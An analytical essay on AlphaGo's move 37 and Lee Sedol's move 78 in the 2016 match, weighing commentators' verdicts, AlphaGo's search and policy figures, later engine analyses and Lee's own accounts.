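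Redmond and Garlock reviewed game two again live on 17 May 2020, and the American Go Association later put the recording on YouTube. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol Game 2, revisited, plus AlphaGo vs. The World* (2020) announced the release in June. Viewers' comments under the video, on the page *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), are mostly about other moments in the game. One viewer suggests that older masters disliked the early peep because they had always imagined it together with the extension along the bottom, which already makes the group strong enough not to need the peep. Without the extension, the peep is of some use. This is a guess, but it supports Kierulf's view that the unusual order of Black's moves was deliberate preparation, at least in its effect.

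Other comments concern a fight in the lower left, on the far side of the board from move 37. According to one viewer, the first move Lee regretted in his post-game analysis was cutting at E5 instead of playing F4. The same viewer recalled that Takao Shinji, a Japanese professional, had judged the result of that fight clearly good for White. In his 2020 review, Redmond argued that the result favoured Black, because Black could squeeze White from the centre, and the viewer found this the most convincing explanation so far. Another move, at D14 on the left, impressed Kim during the game. As the viewer remembered it, Kim said that if AlphaGo knew this move worked, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance.

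These memories, posted by fans four years later, may be wrong in detail. They do suggest that strong players who followed the whole game found it hard to read in several places, and that Lee's own regrets did not begin on the right side.

### Did the stone decide the game?

Hassabis wrote in his anniversary essay that move 37 "proved to be decisive" because, about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be ideally placed for AlphaGo to win. The next day the *Kyunghyang Shinmun* reported that the move had decided game two. VietNamNet went further and said it turned the whole game around, which would mean AlphaGo, playing Black, had been losing before it. Both articles follow the essay and add no analysis.

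Before the anniversary, the British Go Association's match report had already said that move 37 was "apparently" the turning point, although it also called game two very even throughout. People who analysed or played the game explained Lee's loss differently.

| Who | When | Account of game two | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Myungwan | During the game, around move 150 | Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a ko at the top | *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* |
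| Yoo Changhyuk | After the game | Lee played safe, then made mistakes in overtime that probably caused the defeat | Google |
| Redmond | The next day | Lee had a good chance until the middle game, then played a few slack moves | American Go E-Journal |
| An Younggil | In his written commentary | The lead changed hands several times | Go Game Guru |
| Lee | After game three | He had missed chances in game two | British Go Association |

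If Redmond, An and Yoo are right, move 37 did not strictly decide the game, because the lead changed hands several times afterwards and Lee could still have won in overtime. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* came to the same conclusion the day after the game, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37.

Kim's view is the most favourable to Hassabis. If Lee made no real mistakes and still lost, then AlphaGo must have gained ground with good moves, and move 37 is an obvious candidate. American Go E-Journal also quotes Lee as saying after the game that he had not felt ahead at any point, which helps Hassabis's case, although a player who is behind can still miss a chance to catch up. But Kim did not single out move 37, and he was speaking with about 60 moves to go, before most of the overtime play that Yoo blamed. His words also come from a forum poster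 who had tuned in late.

The professionals kept changing their minds about who was ahead, so they were not reliable judges of this game either. The several changes of lead that An described may partly be changes in his own evaluation. The human accounts therefore give good reason to doubt that the game was decided by move 37, but they cannot establish when it was decided.

Hassabis's claim is harder to test because he doesn't say which fight or group the stone affected a hundred moves later, around move 137 of 211. The best candidate is probably the squeeze on the right side that pushed White back to the second line, since P10 is close enough to have supported it. A gain of about eight points would matter in a game where Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned, by the British Go Association's count. But with a margin of this size, several moves can each look decisive. Kierulf's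 ten points of black territory would matter just as much, and so would any of the slack moves Redmond had in mind.

It is also common for a stone to be useful a hundred moves later. By move 137 the board is crowded, and an uncaptured stone near the middle will nearly always be helping a group or marking the edge of a territory. To establish foresight, someone would have to show that P10 was worth more in the later fighting than P7 or another reasonable move would have been, and that AlphaGo's search had reached far enough ahead to detect this.

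The move might also have decided the game through its effect on Lee. The *Stonefight* writer argues that P10 was a psychological blow even if it did not win on the board. He compares it with Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue, in which, by his own analysis, Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form. Lee spent an eighth of his total time on one reply, ran into overtime, and seemed to make mistakes there, which fits Yoo's explanation of the defeat.

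Lee's other games make this argument less convincing, since he also used up his time in games three and four, and won game four in overtime. With the extra minutes, he might have avoided some of his errors in game two, but nobody has shown which ones, or measured whether he played below his usual level after move 37. It is plausible that the lost time hurt his play, but any effect on his state of mind is speculative.

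### What KataGo would have played

KataGo is a Go program made after the match, and much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. AI Sensei, a website for computer analysis of Go games, used it to review game two in December 2019. KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played AlphaGo's move 37.

An exchange is a move together with the opponent's expected answer. Players make exchanges before a main move to gain a small advantage that may no longer be available afterwards, when the opponent might answer differently. The criticism is therefore of the timing of P10 and not the choice of it, though AI Sensei does not specify which exchange KataGo would have played first. This is strong evidence that the move was not a mistake. It also counts against Redmond's first preference, P7, because KataGo could choose any point on the board and did not choose P7 even after the exchange.

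KataGo combines neural networks with tree search, as AlphaGo does, so the two programs may favor the same moves, and KataGo's agreement is not fully independent evidence. But by 2019 KataGo was strong enough that its agreement is better evidence than the doubts of any commentator who had a few minutes and a demonstration board.

AI Sensei's short verdict does not include the margin between P10 and the next best move. If the margin was large, an ordinary move would have greatly reduced AlphaGo's chance of winning, and Hassabis's "decisive" would have some basis, even if it was an exaggeration. If the margin was only about a percentage point, P10 would still be the best move, but AlphaGo could have played P7 with nearly the same chance of winning.

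## What did AlphaGo's networks and search register at move 37?

AlphaGo's search estimated the margin between P10 and the next best move. DeepMind's staff looked up move 37 in the program's files within a day of game two, but they reported a different number, a probability of about 1 in 10,000, which doesn't measure how much better P10 was than P7.

### Where the figure comes from

Redmond gave the earliest dated account on 11 March 2016, when he told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers "dug into the files" and found that the possibility of playing the move was "something like one in ten thousand". As he understood it, the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search, and AlphaGo made it its first choice after analysing the variations.

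Silver gave a longer account to a Wired reporter, in an article written after game four. The blog post *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) reprints it. Silver spent the games in AlphaGo's control room, where screens showed the program's running prediction of the result next to the commentators' broadcasts. When move 37 appeared, he understood it no better than the audience did. After the game, while everyone was praising the move, he went back to the control room and looked through the calculations behind it.

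The programmer in Redmond's story may well be Silver or a colleague who was with him. If so, Redmond and Silver were describing the same search through the files, and their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figure. After the match, Google wrote that, according to "our data", a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78. Because the figure is so round and Redmond qualified it with "something like", it is safest to read it as an order of magnitude.

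Silver looked up move 37's prior of 1 in 10,000 because the move was already famous. Neither he nor Google gave the priors of AlphaGo's other moves in game two, such as the early peep at move 15, so outsiders can't tell whether AlphaGo rarely played moves with such low priors or did so in most games.

### What the figure measures

The figure is the policy network's estimate of the probability that a strong human would play P10 in that position. Silver told the reporter that AlphaGo calculates such a probability for each move. "That's how it guides the moves it considers," he said. The position had almost certainly never come up before, so the network generalised from other positions in its training games rather than counting how often humans had chosen P10 there.

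A low prior probability is weak evidence against a move, because strong players usually avoid bad moves. But the network would give an equally low probability to a good move that humans overlook, so a low figure does not mean that AlphaGo judged the move bad.

Retellings changed the meaning of the figure almost immediately. Redmond's "possibility of playing that move" could mean the chance that AlphaGo would play it, which must have been much higher than one in 10,000. The Wired article has the meaning right at first, but then says that no professional would play the move, although the network had learned mostly from strong amateurs. The British Go Association's match report went further, with an unattributed quotation that the move "would never be played by a human player", even though the figure was small rather than zero.

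Before move 37 there were 36 stones on the board and 325 empty points. A player choosing among these at random would pick P10 once in 325 tries on average, so the policy network's figure of one in 10,000 was about thirty times lower than chance. But most of the 325 points were very bad moves, and a trained network gives nearly all of its probability to a few candidates, so many other points may have had priors just as low. If 200 of them did, the network's estimate would still be that a human plays one of those 200 in about 2% of such positions. P10's rank among the legal moves would show how unusual the move was by the network's estimate, but neither Silver nor Google gave the rank.

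### Was the move on the edge of the search?

Redmond's picture is fairly good but misleading in one respect. The published method has no boundary between the moves AlphaGo considers and those it ignores, because a neglected move's exploration bonus keeps growing. Redmond's phrase "knocking it up" corresponds to the move's visit count overtaking those of the other moves.

If the search is long enough, the selection rule doesn't require an improbable move to have a very high action value (Q, the average result) to become the most visited. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that move 37 must have had one to overcome its low probability. Suppose that the obvious move has a prior of 0.5 and a win rate near 50%, and that the improbable move does slightly better. When each has half of the visits, the obvious move's exploration bonus is 5 divided by the square root of the total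 visits, using the constant from October 2015. The improbable move becomes the most visited once its lead in Q is larger than that bonus, which shrinks as the search continues.

| Lead of the improbable move in win rate | Total visits before it is the most visited |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | about 16,000 |
| 1 percentage point | about 62,500 |
| 0.5 percentage points | about 250,000 |
| 0.25 percentage points | about 1,000,000 |

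The calculation ignores all other moves and assumes steady averages, although they fluctuate in the first few visits. But it shows that after a long search, a move with a low prior can be chosen with only a small lead in average value. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is therefore compatible with AlphaGo rating P10 far above the alternatives or only a fraction of a percentage point above them.

The size of the lead also affects the answer to Bailey's main question, whether the same trained program would have played P10 again. Bailey counts the sampling of moves during the search as one source of chance. But in the published method, the search follows the move with the highest score, and chance enters mainly through the rollouts and the random rotation of the board. These would rarely have changed AlphaGo's choice if P10 led by two percentage points. If it led by only a quarter of a point, AlphaGo might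 have chosen a different move in another run, and P10 would have been partly luck. DeepMind could have tested this by running the position a few hundred times, but neither Silver nor Redmond mentions a rerun.

Redmond's account also suggests that AlphaGo discovered the move's merits during that one turn. This may be wrong, because AlphaGo searched while Lee was thinking and kept the relevant part of the search tree. If its search had favored Q11 as Lee's next move, P10 could have had thousands of visits before Lee played.

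It is harder to say which part of the program was responsible for the move. Redmond credits the analysis of variations, which would be the tree search. The Wired article gives more credit to training, and says AlphaGo drew on millions of moves from games against itself. If training was responsible, the log should show a high value network output for the position right after P10. If the search was responsible, that first output should be unremarkable, and the average should rise as the search looks several moves further. The rollouts might also have favoured P10 when the value network did not. Silver could probably see all of this when he went through the calculations, but the article reports only the prior.

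### Win rates in game two

Hassabis described AlphaGo's estimate in words at the press conference. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), he said the program was "increasingly confident that it was winning in the second half of the game". The American Go E-Journal reports him saying that it was confident of victory from the midway point. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* gives a secondhand report of a steady advantage over the last quarter. The accounts differ on whether the advantage was steady or growing, but all three agree that AlphaGo's estimate put it ahead late in the game.

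The midpoint of a 211-move game is around move 105, nearly 70 moves after move 37. These statements are therefore evidence about the later middle game and the endgame. They do not show that the estimate was high at move 37 or that it rose there. Neither Hassabis nor Google, in its log entry for the day, gave a percentage.

AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances may well have been slightly below 50% when it played move 37. Fan's commentary on game five mentions that AlphaGo rated White's chances higher, presumably because of komi, and it was playing Black in game two. If its estimate began a little under 50% and was high by the midpoint, it rose somewhere in between. The rise could have come from any of Black's 53 moves up to move 105 or from a mistake in any of White's 52, and nothing Hassabis said singles out move 37 (P10).

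Silver, Redmond and Google all quote the 1 in 10,000 without a win rate from just before or just after the move. The likeliest place for one is Fan's commentary on game two, since Garlock mentioned real-time assessments in the published set. Fan's commentary on game five gives an idea of how densely such figures appear:

| Point in game five | AlphaGo's win rate, playing White |
|---|---|
| Move 26 | 56% |
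| Move 68 | above 70% |
| Move 80 | 76% |
| Move 90 | 84% |
| Move 106 | 86% |
| Move 144 | 92% |

Fan gave these win rates for stages of the game, and the first two are 42 moves apart. A similar set for game two could easily miss the turn when AlphaGo played P10. Fan also doesn't say whether the win rates come from the value network or the whole search.

Even win-rate estimates from immediately before and after P10 would be easy to misread, because the search's estimate before a move already assumes that AlphaGo will play the best move it has found. Playing that move should therefore leave the estimate about the same, however brilliant the move is. If the estimate rose while AlphaGo was still searching, that would suggest the search had found something it had missed earlier. A rise after Lee's reply at P11 would mean that AlphaGo rated the reply as weaker than the one it had predicted. Measuring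 how much P10 mattered would require comparing its average result with that of P7 or another normal move at the end of the same search. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether AlphaGo rated P10 as a great move or as one of several good ones.

Silver himself was unsure whether to trust the estimate. He told the reporter that during games he had both AlphaGo's evaluation and the opinions of the commentators, who disagreed among themselves, and that it was hard to know what to believe.

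### Did AlphaGo know, foresee or plan?

The Wired article opens with the claim that AlphaGo knew its move would make no sense to the humans watching, and played it anyway. The prior supports this in a narrow sense, because it correctly rated P10 as a move people would not expect. In any stronger sense of "knew", the published method contradicts the claim. The search used the prior to decide where to look, and would have used it in the same way if the network had learned from self-play and had no connection with human habits. The people in the control room knew that the prior was about humans, but nothing in the program represented this, and AlphaGo did not set out to break with custom. The low prior delayed the search's exploration of P10, and the search selected the move despite it.

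Silver also said that AlphaGo discovered the move "through its own process of introspection and analysis". "Analysis" is a fair word for tree search. The reporter had doubts about "introspection" and left readers to decide whether it was right. The word is at best a loose metaphor, because AlphaGo examined positions on the board and none of its published components examined its own reasoning.

Judging by how its search works, AlphaGo could hardly have had a specific plan for the hundred moves after move 37. Many people credit it with such foresight because Hassabis later claimed that the stone turned out to be ideally placed about a hundred moves on. If a million simulations started from P10 and 70% of them followed the main line at every step, only about 46 would be left after 28 moves. That is barely above 40, the threshold at which the version that played Fan Hui added a position to its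 tree. The search goes deeper in forced sequences because almost all the visits follow a single reply, but a hundred moves of ordinary play between strong players aren't forced.

AlphaGo could have had a weaker kind of foresight. Every rollout ran to the end of the game, and the value network had learned from final results. If central stones like P10 tend to be useful late in the game, both could raise the position's evaluation without representing any particular use for the stone. Whether this happened at move 37 is untested, but it would show up in a comparison of the value and rollout averages for P10 and P7.

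Kierulf observed that the shoulder hit made the peep at move 15 and the follow-up at move 29 work, but by the same arithmetic, AlphaGo probably did not plan this sequence when it played the peep. The shoulder hit at P10 was then 22 moves away. If 70% of simulations followed the main line at each move, about 390 out of a million would have reached that depth, where the exploration bonus for a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 is worth only half a percentage point. AlphaGo would therefore hardly ever have tried P10. It chose each move afresh from the current position, and a good player who does that will often find uses for stones already on the board.

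The most popular explanation of the move, that AlphaGo valued influence in the centre, is untested. On the day of the game, a poster in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* wondered whether P10 showed how important and misunderstood the centre still was. Google wrote after the match that AlphaGo could look "globally" across a board and find solutions humans would not consider. Neither the prior nor Hassabis's remarks about confidence are evidence for or against this explanation. If AlphaGo gave P10 a high evaluation, the reason could be central influence, but it could also be the link between Black's two right-hand corners or the pressure on Q11.

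DeepMind's access to the data did not necessarily help with this kind of question. In game five, Fan admired AlphaGo's jump at move 40 as much as others had admired P10. He explains that it loosely connected White's groups on the left and right and began to form "an invisible web around the centre". He shows the continuation AlphaGo preferred for several of Lee's moves nearby, but he gives no win rate or AlphaGo variations for the jump itself and argues from letters marked on the board. His explanation is good, but it is his own, and evidence about what the networks responded to would have to come from experiments on the networks themselves.

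### Was the move creative?

People called AlphaGo's play creative before anyone had looked in AlphaGo's files. In its log entry for game two, written the same day, Google said AlphaGo made "a number of creative moves that surprised the expert commentators". Hassabis was more careful that afternoon, saying he was pleased about the surprising and beautiful moves, "according to the commentators". The 1 in 10,000 figure was added to this description later.

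The claim that P10 was creative, in the sense of being both new and good, is well supported. Fan had never seen a human play it, the policy network gave it a very low probability, and KataGo chose the same point in AI Sensei's analysis, after one preliminary exchange. The move was less novel than its reputation suggests, because shoulder hits are an ordinary technique and Takemiya had made similar trades of edge for centre. But human creativity in Go also mostly consists of playing known techniques where nobody else would.

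Lee came to the same conclusion, and his opinion deserves more weight than most because he had to answer the move. In the documentary about the match, he says he had believed AlphaGo was based on probability calculation and was "merely a machine". "But when I saw this move, I changed my mind," he says in the same passage, which Google DeepMind quotes on its AlphaGo page, and he adds that AlphaGo is surely creative.

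AlphaGo chose P10 by calculating probabilities, first of what a human would play and then of who would win, so Lee's contrast between calculating probabilities and being creative is wrong if taken literally. But Lee was right to conclude from the move that AlphaGo was doing more than reproducing likely human moves. The prior confirms that a program that did only that would practically never have played P10. Redmond had made nearly the same point the day after the game, when he said that AlphaGo was good at matching patterns but could "think itself out of that" and find something completely different.

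Those who deny that the move was creative usually point to how AlphaGo found it. The exploration bonus eventually leads a long search to almost every legal move, so AlphaGo did not need an idea to try P10. It also had no preference for originality and could not have explained what was new about the move. These claims are accurate for the published method. If creativity requires intending to do something new, or understanding why it works, AlphaGo's log does not support calling the move creative. But trying a move takes little computation, and AlphaGo must have tried and dropped a great many improbable ones. Its achievement was recognising that this one was good, which it did without help from its designers, who learned of the move when everyone else did.

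The dispute is therefore mostly about the definition, so a complete log would not end it, though it could change how impressive the move looks. If the value network rated P10 highly on its first evaluation, it would have learned something about such positions that human players had not. If the search found the move only after a million simulations and preferred it only slightly, the result would owe more to computing power.

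Silver made a larger claim about a later program, AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi only by playing against itself. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), he credits it with "the essence of creativity", though he was not talking about move 37. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so its discoveries were its own. In Seoul, AlphaGo still had a network trained on human moves, and at move 37 that network steered the search away from P10. The evaluation that led AlphaGo to play there anyway came largely from self-play, the part of the method that AlphaZero kept.

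The figure shows that the move was unusual, but some retellings treat it as proof of more. *Move 37* correctly reports it as a roughly one-in-ten-thousand probability that a human player would choose the move, then concludes that AlphaGo had found "a strategic concept" that humans had not converged on. A low prior for one stone can't establish this. AlphaGo might have played P10 because of a general principle about the centre, or because of details of that position, such as the white stones at Q14 and R14 and Black's poor chances inside the right side. Telling these apart would require checking whether AlphaGo also preferred fifth-line shoulder hits in other positions, and whether the preference disappeared when the details changed.

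## How did professionals judge move 78, and did it work?

Most strong players praised move 78 on the day it was played. Within two days, several professionals had concluded that it should have failed and that AlphaGo had missed the refutation, the reply that makes a move fail. Strong players could check whether the move worked because it was a tactical move in a crowded area, where they could read out the variations. By contrast, the value of move 37 depended on the whole board, so commentators could give several reasonable accounts of it.

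### The position at move 77

Lee had taken territory around the edges and let Black build up the middle. Go players call this strategy amashi, which means taking territory first and then invading or reducing what the opponent has built. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that the strategy reminded Redmond of Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese professional who would jump into huge areas of influence and was nearly impossible to kill there. Redmond thought Lee invaded later than Shuwa did. He also thought Lee had been trying this strategy since game two and that it first worked in game four.

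At move 77, White's invasion of the middle did not look likely to work. White had single stones at K13, J9 and J16 inside Black's area, and three more at N9, N10 and N11 on its right-hand side. If Black had captured or contained them all, the middle would have become Black's territory, and White's territory along the edges would probably not have been enough to win.

Black's weak point was a chain of four stones at M11, M12, N12 and N13. White's stones at N11, O12, O13 and N14 hemmed the chain in on the right, so it relied on K11 and the other black stones to its left. Move 78 went into the gap between M11 and K11, which left the chain with three empty neighbouring points (L12, M13 and M10) and threatened to cut it off from K11. Black would have to use moves to save the chain, giving White time to bring K13 out of the middle.

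A wedge like this is a tesuji, a clever tactical move at close range, and players disagreed about how hard this one was to find. Ormerod, in a Go Game Guru commentary quoted by the sports analysis blogger Lyons, called it a "brilliant tesuji" of a kind that most professionals would not see. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016) started a forum discussion, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, in which one member called the wedge an ordinary, basic technique that AlphaGo should have seen. Another replied that it was much less ordinary with a black stone already at M11, and that Redmond had not anticipated it.

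### The verdicts on the day

After the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) quotes the remark, as does Google's log. Both also report, in nearly identical words, that commentators had noted a brilliant move 78 followed by a mistake by AlphaGo at move 79. The wording in at least one of them was probably copied, so they do not count as two separate records of what the commentators thought.

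Song Taegon, commentating in Korean, said that Lee seemed to read AlphaGo better now and to understand how it moved. This praises Lee's handling of his opponent, and it would be just as true if the move was a trap. Gu Li's verdict became the most famous, but it reached English speakers indirectly. A member of apetresc's thread had heard at the press conference that Gu had called move 78 "a divine move or so".

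On the American Go Association's broadcast, Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee could not find a way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Kim said the correct answer was L10, directly below the wedge stone. AlphaGo had played K10, one point to the left.

Whether professionals praised the move depended largely on whether they had looked at L10. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, checked the videos to see who had covered L10.

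| Professional | Verdict on move 78 | L10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gu Li | "Divine move", as reported at the press conference | Not in the part of his stream about the move |
| Ke Jie | Discussed it on his stream | Not in the part of his stream about the move |
| An Younggil | "Brilliant" | Did not see it while watching, gave a full line later |
| Myungwan Kim, with Hajin Lee | Does not work against a correct answer | Analysed it during the broadcast |
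| Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5 dan | Looked for a good continuation for White | Analysed it after the game and found nothing for White |
| Cho Hyeyeon | Did not work, although it combined several weaknesses | Not mentioned in her reported remark |

Solomon also found that the Korean stream did not cover L10. Another member had heard that Gu and Ke both knew of variations favourable to Lee, but Solomon doubted it after watching their clips. He had watched only the parts of the streams about the wedge, so Gu or Ke may have discussed L10 elsewhere. In the table, the professionals who had examined L10 agreed with one another, and the warmest praise came from people who, as far as anyone could tell, had not examined it yet. This suggests that the professionals did not really disagree about the same variation.

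It's odd that so many strong players missed L10, because it is an atari, a move that threatens to capture a stone on the next turn. Beginners play atari by reflex. One 4-dan amateur in the thread said his first instinct was atari from above and his second was atari from below, at L10. Professionals may have considered the move and dismissed it too early, as another member suggested An did. White has an answer that looks strong, and Black's position seems to collapse unless Black finds a follow-up that isn't obvious.

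### What "divine move" means

The Korean phrase is *sin-ui han su*, "one move of God". Its last word comes from the Chinese character for "hand", which also means a move in Go, so some English accounts call move 78 the "hand of God". Strictly, a divine move is one that a perfect player would choose and that no reply can defeat. The amateur who reported Gu's verdict understood the phrase this way, and thought Gu would not have used it if the move failed against the best resistance.

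But Koreans also use the phrase for any masterstroke, in business or politics as well as in Go, so it need not mean that a move works against perfect replies. Korean newspapers still use it as a kind of title for move 78, long after professionals stopped believing that the move worked in the strict sense. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *[여적] ‘이세돌 78수’ 대 ‘알파고 37수’*, a column from March 2026, does so and also calls game four the only human victory over AI. That claim is now out of date because the top-ranked player Shin Jinseo has since beaten KataGo, though with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, explains.

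Gu spoke during or just after a live game and through at least one interpreter, so his words are weak evidence that he had checked every reply, though they are better evidence of how a top player reacted to a move he had not expected.

### Black K10, the reply in the game

AlphaGo's reply at K10 extended down from K11. It kept K11 safe but did not threaten Lee's wedge stone at L11, which still had empty points above and below it, so White was free to choose the next move. In the diagram, 1 is the wedge, 2 is AlphaGo's reply, and White's moves have odd numbers.

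```
    G H J K L M N O
14  B . . . . B W W
13  B . . W . . B W
12  W . . 5 4 B B W
11  . . . B 1 B W B
10  . B . 2 . 3 W B
 9  . . W . B . W .
 8  . . . . . . 6 .
```

Lee played M10, which connected his stones on the right and reduced AlphaGo's chain of four to two empty neighbouring points. AlphaGo pushed up at L12, putting the wedge stone in atari. Lee played K12 instead of rescuing it. This connected to K13 and threatened AlphaGo's stones from above. AlphaGo could now capture the wedge stone by playing L10, but Lee had used it to build a position on both sides of K11 and gain time.

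AlphaGo then left the fight and played N8, on the lower side of White's stones. White's central group eventually broke out. apetresc thought AlphaGo then wasted the position's remaining possibilities and its play collapsed.

Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was on move 79, its reply to the wedge, according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). He had access to the program's data, and his judgement agrees with Kim's. Why AlphaGo chose K10 does not affect whether L10 was better.

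### Black L10, the refutation

L10 threatened to capture the wedge stone by leaving it with a single empty neighbour, at L12. If White saved the stone by extending there, Black could connect at M10, and the four stones on the right would no longer be in danger. This is why L10 is so much more awkward for White than K10. In the game, Lee took M10 on his next turn.

White's best try is to abandon the wedge stone and attack K11 from the other side. An Younggil posted this variation in the comments under his published analysis, and apetresc's thread reproduced it. Black's moves are odd-numbered, starting with L10, and the W at L11 marks the wedge stone.

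```
    E F G H J K L M N O
14  . W B . . . . B W W
13  . W B . . W . . B W
12  W B W . . 6 . B B W
11  W B 4 . 2 B W B W B
10  B 5 7 B 3 . 1 . W B
 9  . B . . W . B . W .
```

1. Black plays L10, with atari on the wedge stone.
2. White plays J11, next to K11 on the left.
3. Black blocks at J10.
4. White plays G11, with atari on the two black stones at F11 and F12.
5. Black saves them at F10.
6. White plays K12, with atari on K11.
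7. Black lets K11 go and plays G10.

The last move, G10, is the hard one to see because Black is about to lose a stone in the middle of the fight, and the reflex is either to save it or to capture White's wedge stone first. G10 instead completes a solid black line from E10 to J10 and, according to An, prevents a white cut further up, at H14. White could otherwise use that cut to break through Black's left side.

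An continued the line with White capturing the stone at K11 by playing K10, Black blocking at K9, then White M10, Black L15, White J8 and Black L7. White has captured one stone, but White's centre stones are still not safe, and Black has strengthened the top. White's stone at K10 also has only one empty neighbour, K11. If Black captures it by playing there, White can threaten to recapture, so the two sides can fight a ko. Kim had covered the same line on the broadcast and also concluded that it was not good enough for White.

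Another member of the thread, a 3-dan amateur called gamesorry, had at first believed that White could escape after L10. His main line differed from An's mainly because White exchanged H14 for Black's H13 on the way. At the point where Black has to find G10, he considered these alternatives:

| Black's move after White K12 | gamesorry's result |
|---|---|
| L12, capturing the wedge stone | Black fails |
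| H11 | White breaks out, with the help of a ko |
| H12 | White breaks out |
| G10 | White is still in a hard battle |

He added G10 only after watching a video that Solomon had posted. Before that, he had tried three moves for Black and found that each gave White what White wanted. So a player could find L10 and still easily give it up after failing to see how Black survives the follow-up. This helps explain why An missed L10 while watching, and it is better evidence that the move was difficult than the general claim that it was brilliant.

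### What White had left

Even if Black had refuted move 78, Lee could still have fought the ko, but apetresc thought he was unlikely to win it because Black had many threats around N8.

White could also have given up on breaking out. A member called Kirby found a website where this was the preferred approach. In its line, White answers L10 at H14, plays J14 after Black H13, and then uses the weaknesses in Black's upper left to reduce Black's territory along the top. White keeps the initiative and finishes with N7 to gain more on the right. By the website's estimate, White would take about ten points from Black at the top and gain about fifteen on the right, which would leave the game difficult for White but close enough to play on.

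These estimates come from one unnamed analyst, and Kirby said he was not strong enough to check them. Still, he thought this line was better for White than the one An had given. In this line, Lee would not automatically have lost after move 78 if AlphaGo had played L10. He would probably have been behind in a long endgame, against a program that had been very reliable in endgames until then.

### From "brilliant" to "didn't actually work"

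Redmond changed his mind about move 78 within a day. On Monday 14 March, the rest day before game five, he told Garlock that he had reviewed game four carefully and was convinced the move "didn't actually work". He was still fascinated by its variations and by what had happened to AlphaGo.

His change of mind is not entirely independent evidence, because he had gone over the key points with DeepMind's team on Sunday night and again at breakfast on Monday. They could have shown him how AlphaGo's search had evaluated the position. Kim had reached the same conclusion during the broadcast without that help, so his verdict is more useful, though fewer people heard it.

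An gave the best line against move 78 but still praised it. In the commentary Lyons quotes, he called the game a masterpiece, the move "brilliant" and Lee's play after it perfect, though he also wrote that the move seemed to provoke a strange miscalculation by AlphaGo. Ormerod described move 78 as the only move that would keep Lee in contention, which could be true even if the move would fail against a good answer.

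A member of the thread had heard from Hajin that the wedge does work if White plays it before "the cut". He asked whether anyone had the sequence, but did not specify which cut he meant. Nobody can check the claim without the sequence, but if it is right, Lee found a sound idea a few moves too late, and the search for the decisive error in game four should include White's earlier moves.

### Lee's own explanations

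Lee spoke modestly about move 78 at the press conference after the game. Kirby copied his words into the thread in Korean with an English translation. Lee said he had expected to find something that worked more easily, and when he didn't, he worried that he was going to lose again. Despite looking hard, he could find no other move, and the praise for it puzzled him. He neither claimed to have read the variations to a win nor described the move as a trap.

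In November 2019, shortly after retiring, Lee explained the win differently. CNN (2019) reports that he told the Yonhap news agency it was probably due to a bug. Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* quotes him as saying that move 78 "was not a move that should be countered straightforwardly", and that similar bugs still occurred in Fine Art, a Chinese Go program. The English quotation is puzzling because the correct answer, L10, is very straightforward. The translation may be at fault, since the usual Korean construction for "must not be answered that way" can also mean "does not work if answered that way". The second meaning fits both the analysis and his remark about a bug.

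The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019) also attributes Lee's win to a bug in AlphaGo's response to his "tricky" play. Lee seems to use "bug" loosely to mean a bizarre failure by a strong program. He had no access to AlphaGo's code, so his remark is not evidence of a programming error.

He went further at an anniversary event at Seoul National University on 5 March 2026. Dong-Ilbo's *‘알파고 10주년’ 이세돌 “AI, 그냥 신이다…인간 능력으론 한계”* (2026) quotes him as saying that he deliberately played something other than the correct move in order to cause a bug, and that this was the most human decision he could have made. 김 (2026), in *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”*, covering the same event for the *Seoul Shinmun*, has him saying that he would never have played it against a human. It was the first and last time, he said, that he had knowingly played against his own beliefs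 about Go. (The newspaper prints the number as 68, evidently a slip for 78.)

The 2016 and 2026 accounts are hard to reconcile completely. If Lee could find no other move, he should have played L11 against a human too, or resigned. He may have meant that it was the only move with a chance against AlphaGo. In that case, he had seen or suspected that it failed against a good answer, and chose it because he thought AlphaGo might not find one. That would explain his surprise at being praised for a move he did not believe in.

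Lee's intention may also have grown clearer in the retelling. By 2026, he had heard for ten years that the move did not work, and "I wanted to cause a bug" is a more satisfying explanation than "I could not find anything better". The press conference took place within hours of the move, so it deserves more weight as a record of what he was thinking. Still, some evidence from that day supports the later account. Kirby noticed that the commentators on Baduk TV remarked more than once that Lee was playing differently from how he would play against a human professional. Their remarks were about his play in general, so they support the idea that he was trying to find AlphaGo's weaknesses, but they don't show that he chose move 78 for that reason.

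### What later engines found

In 2018, an amateur tested move 78 with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. He used a network of ten blocks, or groups of layers, which was small by later standards. From the position after move 77, the program gave Black a win rate above 80%. It then searched for White's best move for about five million playouts, which are comparable to AlphaGo's simulations, but never explored Lee's move at L11.

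This part of the test provides little evidence about whether L11 was good, because Leela Zero never evaluated the move. It mainly suggests that Leela Zero's policy network also gave L11 a very low prior. The estimate for Black is more informative because it matches the human view that Lee was behind and needed something unusual.

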